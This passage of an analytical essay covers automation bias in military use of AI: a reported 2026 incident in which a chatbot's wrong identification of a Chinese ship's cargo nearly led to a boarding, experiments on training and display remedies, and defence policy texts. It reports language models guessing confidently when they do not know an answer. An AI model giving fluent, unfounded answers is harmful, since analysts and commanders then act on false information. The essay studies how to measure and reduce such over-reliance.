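In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN revealed that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

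Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four unnamed sources thought the episode had "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

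Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias, though he notes that CNN's story does not explain how the analyst used the AI to reach the conclusion. The analyst clearly accepted a wrong answer, but it is less certain that better information was available and that the analyst neglected it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

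Automation bias is a poor explanation for the commanders' reliance on the report, because they thought it was an analyst's work. The report looked like any other, and officials seem to have discovered only later that a chatbot had supplied its contents. Even a commander who knew how often chatbots make things up could not have applied that knowledge. In the experiments, by contrast, participants always knew which advice came from a machine.

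The chatbot's accuracy on such questions is unknown, and so is the number of similar reports that were correct. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before but gave no count. The accounts also differ on who caught this one. Schuler and The Maritime Executive credit officials who examined the report, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The military's safeguards worked, though late, if a routine check exposed the error, but the next false report may get further if someone found this one by chance.

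### What accident records leave out

All these cases became public because something went wrong. Nobody opens an inquiry when an operator follows correct advice, and there is usually no accident to investigate when she rejects a wrong label. An air-defence officer who correctly ignores a false track on a routine day may not even record it. One famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it as an attack. His story is well known because the stakes were so high.

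Without such records, the number of accidents can give a misleading impression of how much people rely on their software. Consider two forces that each classify 10,000 aircraft, with software of different accuracy:

| | Less accurate software | More accurate software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classifications | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that operators follow | 10% | 50% |
| Accidents | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that operators catch | 900 | 50 |

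The operators with the more accurate software are five times as likely to follow a wrong classification, but they have half as many accidents. An investigator who saw only the accidents might conclude that this group was more careful. If operators use the software more often, accidents can increase even as the operators become more vigilant, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that they had become less careful.

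None of these cases provides both numbers needed to calculate how often people followed wrong advice. Lavender had a reported error rate of about 10%, but there is no reliable count of the wrong names that reviewers approved or rejected. For Patriot, the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft are known, but the number of false classifications that crews rejected is not. Armed forces also have good reason to keep accuracy figures secret, because an enemy could use them to find out when a system fails.

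Accidents also tend to expose commission errors more than omission errors. If an operator fires at a friendly aircraft, investigators can trace the loss to her decision through the wreckage and the firing record. If she misses an enemy missile that the software also failed to flag, the result looks like a successful enemy attack, and investigators may blame the radar or the shortage of defences. None of the cases above is a clear omission error, although such errors were common in the laboratory.

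Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge a decision. After a mistaken shootdown, they know the software's classification was wrong and can pick out the clues the crew should have noticed. The same clues may have been present in many cases where the software was right. A fairer test would be to give the recorded information to other trained crews, some with the software's classification and some without, and compare how many choose to fire.

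These cases show that people do act on machines' mistakes in war, and that the consequences can be severe. They also reveal causes that a simulator leaves out, such as a disconnected database or a procedure that allows only 20 seconds. But they can't show whether the Patriot crew would have been more sceptical of less accurate software, or of software whose accuracy varied from week to week. A force could begin to find out by recording every recommendation, what the operator did with it and, where known, what the target turned out to be.

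## Tests of remedies and what militaries require

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, up to an hour of practice, the simplest remedy, did not make people less complacent. Practice by hand teaches people to read the gauges but doesn't show them how the software fails, so several researchers have let people experience failures before those failures have serious consequences.

### Training with failures

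In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed data from 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, gas flows and graphs. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail. For about half the students, it missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure these students found out. The others saw it handle all ten correctly.

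In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the rates were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one real failure had helped the first group about as much as training had helped the second.

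This is better evidence of a first-failure effect than the single-failure experiments provide, because the same people faced the same kind of failure twice. The trained students did equally well on both faults, which suggests that the second was not easier to notice. However, each group had only about ten people.

The test ended with a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students accepted. The training made almost no difference here. Students who had learned not to rely on the aid to report every fault still trusted its diagnoses. An earlier experiment by Manzey's group used wrong diagnoses in training instead. According to Bahner and colleagues, those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong. An air-defence unit that trains only with false "hostile" labels may therefore be no better at noticing an enemy aircraft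 that the software fails to flag.

Seeing a wrong diagnosis seems to protect people against the next one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task that ended with a wrong diagnosis. Half had already seen one at the start of the session.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
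|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 20.4% | 4.5% |

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one. That counts against the idea that every success makes people less careful, although 20 successes in two hours is a short history compared with months of service. The benefit of an earlier failure looks smaller after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but groups of 22 people are too small to tell whether it was fading. Soldiers would need the benefit to last much longer than two hours.

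The early failure had less effect on how much the students checked than on their errors. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen a failure looked at 97% of the information needed to verify correct diagnoses, and the others looked at 92%. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to detect the mistake. Four of those five seem to have looked at the information without taking it in. Training that only requires operators to open more screens might not address this problem.

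Showing operators software failures in training addresses two parts of the accuracy profile, how rare failures are and what type they are. Operators see their first failure where it harms nobody, and training can include both false labels and missing ones. It may also make operators too suspicious. Suppose software is wrong twice in 10,000 cases, and training halves the share of wrong labels that operators follow but makes them reject one correct label in 500. The training prevents at most one error and adds about 20. If jamming cuts accuracy to 70%, the same training could prevent as many as 1,500 errors over the same number of cases and would add about 14. Operators therefore also need to learn when to be suspicious.

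### Telling operators how often the machine is wrong

A cheaper remedy is to tell people about the machine's errors. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 young adults who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images throughout, but it had two settings:

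| Setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 |

The experimenters told half the participants which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate. These participants trusted the software more. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more alarms, whereas informed participants hardly changed. But the information did not make people better at telling mines from harmless objects.

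Participants also gained little from the software itself. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it and 81% or 82% with it. If their errors had been independent of the software's, combining the two judgments in the best way would have given an accuracy of about 92%. The highest achievable accuracy was probably lower, since some images must have been hard for both. Even so, people who knew the false-alarm rate did not know when to trust the software over their own judgment.

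The experimenters' script misleadingly gave people false-alarm rates of 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those rates applied only to images without a mine. The rates across all images were 12% and 6%.

This mistake is easy to make, and in operations it could be much more serious. In the experiment, half the images contained a mine. Suppose only one in 1,000 does, and the software finds 90% of mines and raises false alarms on 24% of the other images. Only about one alarm in 270 would be right. An officer who knew only the 24% false-alarm rate might expect three alarms in four to be right. She needs to know how often alarms are right where she is working, which depends on how common mines are there.

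Showing an aid's reliability at the moment of decision may also help. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project that included three experiments on aids for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. People's trust did not always match an aid's reliability, but it guided how they used the aid. In the third experiment, people distinguished targets better when the display included a graphic that degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the main display rather than separate. Knocton's participants heard the false-alarm rate once, before a block of 100 images, which may be why it helped them less. Other experiments that showed people how likely each piece of advice was to be right have had mixed results.

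A single accuracy figure also doesn't show when a system is likely to fail. If a classifier is right on 95% of aircraft in clear weather and 70% in fog, and there is fog on one day in five, its overall accuracy is 90%. An operator for whom checking is worthwhile only when accuracy is below 87.5%, as in the earlier example, would never check if she knew only the overall figure, but would check in fog if she knew the figure for each condition. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants, who knew how accuracy depended on context, caught more failures than people in earlier experiments. This remedy is weaker in war because the manufacturer may not know the conditions in which the system fails, especially if the enemy creates them.

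### Showing the machine's reasoning

An operator who can see how software reached its recommendation can check it for mistakes instead of relying on the software's average accuracy. This worked only partly in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, which used software that was 65% or 90% accurate to help people choose uncrewed vehicles. When the recommendation was correct, people who saw how the software had adjusted its scores accepted the plan and correctly judged whether its supporting information was accurate in 94% of cases, compared with 88% for people with the simpler display. They also made correct decisions about four and a half seconds faster and reported less workload.

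The improvement was mostly among users of the less accurate software, who had been rejecting good plans or misjudging the information behind them. The detailed display did not help people reject wrong plans. Users of the 90% accurate software accepted about a third of those plans with or without it. The display therefore made people less likely to neglect good advice but left automation bias about the same. An air force that tested such a display only for speed and acceptance of correct advice would have considered it a success.

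Confidence ratings did not reduce over-reliance in an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Fifty-six students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while software recommended turning left or right. Some of them also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation. These students followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for those who saw no ratings.

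The difference was not significant. Given the reported standard errors, the ratings could have lowered the rate at which participants followed the advice by up to about eight percentage points or raised it by up to 26. A modest benefit is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence of one.

The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy:

| Difficulty of the collision problem | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
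|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The software's accuracy fell from 100% to 58% on the difficult problems, while the ratings fell only from the high seventies to the high sixties. A student who thought she could choose correctly 60% of the time would have had reason to follow every recommendation, even though she was as good as the software on the difficult problems. Ratings that matched the software's accuracy might have worked better.

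The same paper's two experiments also produced an encouraging result. In the first, 72 students learned beforehand that the software took the rules of navigation into account. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an earlier study without this explanation. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations that broke the usual rule of turning right. But the software had changed between the studies too, and Pharmer and colleagues did not randomly assign people to them, so the explanation may not have caused the difference.

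The two experiments are weak evidence of how accuracy affects over-reliance. Turn recommendations were right 87.5% of the time in the first and 75% in the second, and students followed about 68% and 56% of the wrong ones. This fits the idea that people check less accurate software more carefully. However, the share of wrong recommendations followed differed more between the first experiment and the earlier study, although the software was about equally accurate in both. In the second experiment, the software also erred only on moderate and difficult problems, where students were less inclined to follow it anyway.

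### Returning the task to the operator

Another approach is to take the software away for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants the familiar combination of gauge monitoring, tracking and fuel management over three half-hour sessions. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, while in another group only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Both groups caught more of the automation's failures afterwards than people whose gauges stayed automated throughout.

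This remedy may work by interrupting the habit of looking away or by reminding people what a fault looks like. It doesn't change the software's accuracy or give people any information about it. It would also help operators keep the skills they need if the software stops working altogether.

How many errors manual practice adds depends on how much more accurate the software is than the operator. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 80% of aircraft correctly. With software that is 99% accurate, she follows 60% of its errors and accepts all its correct advice, so she gets 0.6% of cases wrong. If she works by hand for ten minutes in every 90, her errors in those ten minutes alone amount to 2.2% of all cases. Even if the practice made her perfect for the other 80 minutes, she would make more mistakes than before.

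She could avoid this by doing the manual work on recorded aircraft during quiet periods. Alternatively, the software could withhold its label until she has given her own answer, as in the West Point survey. She would then examine every aircraft herself and still get a second opinion, but she would lose most of the time the software was supposed to save. With ten seconds for each aircraft, she may not have time to both examine it and consider the software's label.

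### Varying accuracy on purpose

Since people in the founding experiment caught more failures when accuracy varied, an armed force might consider making good software worse from time to time. This would reduce the number of errors that get through only if

(1 − *a*₂) · *f*₂ < (1 − *a*₁) · *f*₁

where *a*₁ and *f*₁ are the accuracy and the following rate on wrong advice with constant software, and *a*₂ and *f*₂ are the averages with variable software. If the rates from the founding experiment carried over (67% with constant accuracy and 18% with variable), variation would pay only as long as it multiplied the software's errors by less than about 3.7.

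| Software | Errors in 10,000 cases | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99% accurate | 100 | 67 |
| Alternates between 99% and 90% | 550 | 99 |
| Alternates between 99% and 97% | 200 | 36 |

The attractive result in the last row depends on people staying alert, and nobody has shown that such a slight variation would keep them alert. The swings in the founding experiment were much larger, and participants had two other tasks. A commander would also have to make the software less accurate first and hope that operators became more vigilant. Some of the 36 remaining errors would be mistakes she had deliberately introduced, perhaps about friendly aircraft. Operators who knew the schedule could relax during the periods of higher accuracy.

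Airport security has a safer way to show people more failures. Screening software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of ordinary luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught them. This adds no danger, and screeners learn about misses they would otherwise never have discovered.

A military equivalent would mix deliberately mislabeled recordings of known aircraft among the real ones. Labels on real aircraft would not change, so the software would remain as accurate in actual decisions. Operators would encounter errors more often and learn about those they missed, which would correct their overestimate of the software's accuracy when errors go unnoticed. Participants in Bahner's experiment improved sharply between the first and second missed alarms, which suggests that even an occasional planted error could help.

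Planted errors can themselves cause harm. An operator might fire at an aircraft that isn't there, or warn other units about it, before anyone could tell her it was a test. Tests also take attention away from real tracks. If the software makes one real error a month and the crew gets one planted error a day, about 97% of the errors the crew discovers will be tests. Some operators may start to assume that every strange track is a test, and react slowly when one is real.

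Planted errors therefore suit intelligence analysis better than a battery with a minute to decide. An analyst's judgment about a satellite image may not lead to action for hours, which leaves time to withdraw a test image. The system would still have to keep test images off the real target list, since a planted missile launcher on that list would be much more dangerous than a lapse of attention.

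Operators would also need a reason to care about planted errors. Under the rational account, knowing that many errors are harmless tests gives an operator no more reason to check, because real errors are still just as rare. A commander could provide a reason by counting the test results in evaluations, so that operators lose something themselves when they miss an error. The tests should then resemble the software's real failures, or operators will learn to catch only the tests.

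### Advice from language models

A language model's accuracy differs from one question to the next, and users usually can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong. A model may be right about the range of a common missile and wrong about the cargo of a particular ship, but describe both in the same fluent style. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship may have been accurate on most other questions.

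AI models also differ in how often they guess, rather than decline to answer, when they cannot answer a question correctly. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in October and November 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59%.

These figures are percentages of the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions in 100. One guesses on 59% of the other 30 and gives about 18 wrong answers, so a fifth of all its answers are wrong. The other guesses on 4% and gives about one wrong answer, so less than 2% of its answers are wrong. An analyst can safely rely on the second model far more than on the first, although a test that counted only correct answers would rank them equally.

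Varying accuracy kept users alert in the founding experiment, but it may not do so with language models. In the experiment, accuracy changed in ten-minute blocks, and anyone who looked at the gauge could see a failure. A language model may give a good answer seconds after a bad one, and the user may never discover which was which. Zhang's experiment with advisers of different accuracy is a closer comparison. When their advice came in random order, accuracy no longer significantly affected how people handled wrong advice.

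Telling an analyst the model's average accuracy won't help her much, because she needs to know whether it is right about the question in front of her. Links to the original documents would help if they led to evidence she could read herself. A written explanation from the same model might only repeat its mistake in more detail. Commanders could also add questions with known answers to an analyst's work, including some the model usually gets wrong, and count how many of the model's wrong answers end up in her reports.

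### What the rules require

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. The directive covers some weapons in which a person chooses the target, such as those whose software cues or prioritises targets for an operator. Planning software that is not part of a weapon system may fall outside it.

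These requirements concern when a system's advice is accurate and when it isn't. A test against an adaptive enemy can reveal the conditions in which software fails, and a clear display may help an operator notice them. But a system could pass an accuracy test and a display review without anyone measuring what operators do when its advice is wrong.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Under its training provision, states should ensure that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgments and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. It does not specify what the training should contain or how a state would know that it had worked. A one-hour lecture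 on automation bias might meet the provision, although most of Bahner's students who had only heard a warning still missed the aid's first failure.

A 2025 draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons goes a little further by including measures to detect automation bias as well as mitigate it. Detecting it implies measuring it in some way, but the draft does not specify how. None of the three texts requires an armed force to measure how often its operators follow wrong advice.

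The emphasis on training also leaves out some causes of automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace it to technical design and organisations as well as users. If an officer has only 20 seconds for each target, training does not give her more time, and a state could meet the declaration's training provision without changing that limit.

### Measuring the following rate on wrong advice

Before accepting a system, an armed force could measure how often operators follow its wrong advice. The test would need recorded cases with known answers, and operators working with their usual time limits and other duties. One group would use software that was right on 90 of 100 aircraft, and another would use software that was right on 98. The second version's two mistakes would also appear in the first version, at the same points in the session. A third group would judge the same aircraft without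 advice.

Comparing the groups on the two shared mistakes would show whether operators followed wrong advice more often when the software was more accurate. The group without advice would show how many operators would have made the same mistakes alone. As in the earlier calculation, each group would need about 93 people for a good chance of detecting a difference if operators followed the wrong advice 50% of the time in one group and 70% in another.

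One of the shared mistakes should be a wrong label and the other a missing alarm, because Bahner's results suggest that people can be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. The test also has to count how often operators reject correct advice, or a unit could get a perfect score by ignoring the software. If operators give their own answer first, the test should record both answers, so that agreeing with a wrong label is not counted as rejecting it, as it was in the West Point survey.

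Trust questionnaires cannot replace these counts. Pharmer and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier experiments, which found that people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. A better addition to the counts would be to ask each operator, immediately after a wrong recommendation, what she had looked at and what it showed, as Reichenbach and colleagues did. Her answers and the computer's log would help show whether she had failed to look, looked without taking anything in, or seen the contradiction and accepted the advice anyway. More time might help in the first case, and a clearer display in the second.

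The force could also test the effect of constant accuracy by adding two groups whose software had the same average accuracy. One group's software would be right on 90% of aircraft throughout, and the other's would alternate between periods of 100% and 80% accuracy. Both versions would again make a few identical mistakes, which should come during the 80% periods because the alternating version would make no mistakes in the 100% periods.

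The force should repeat the test after several months of service, and in simulated jamming or bad weather. It might be acceptable for operators to follow 60% of the software's wrong labels when only two labels in 10,000 are wrong. If accuracy fell to 70% and operators still followed 60% of the wrong labels, they would accept 1,800 errors in 10,000 cases, and the force would need a rule for switching the software off.
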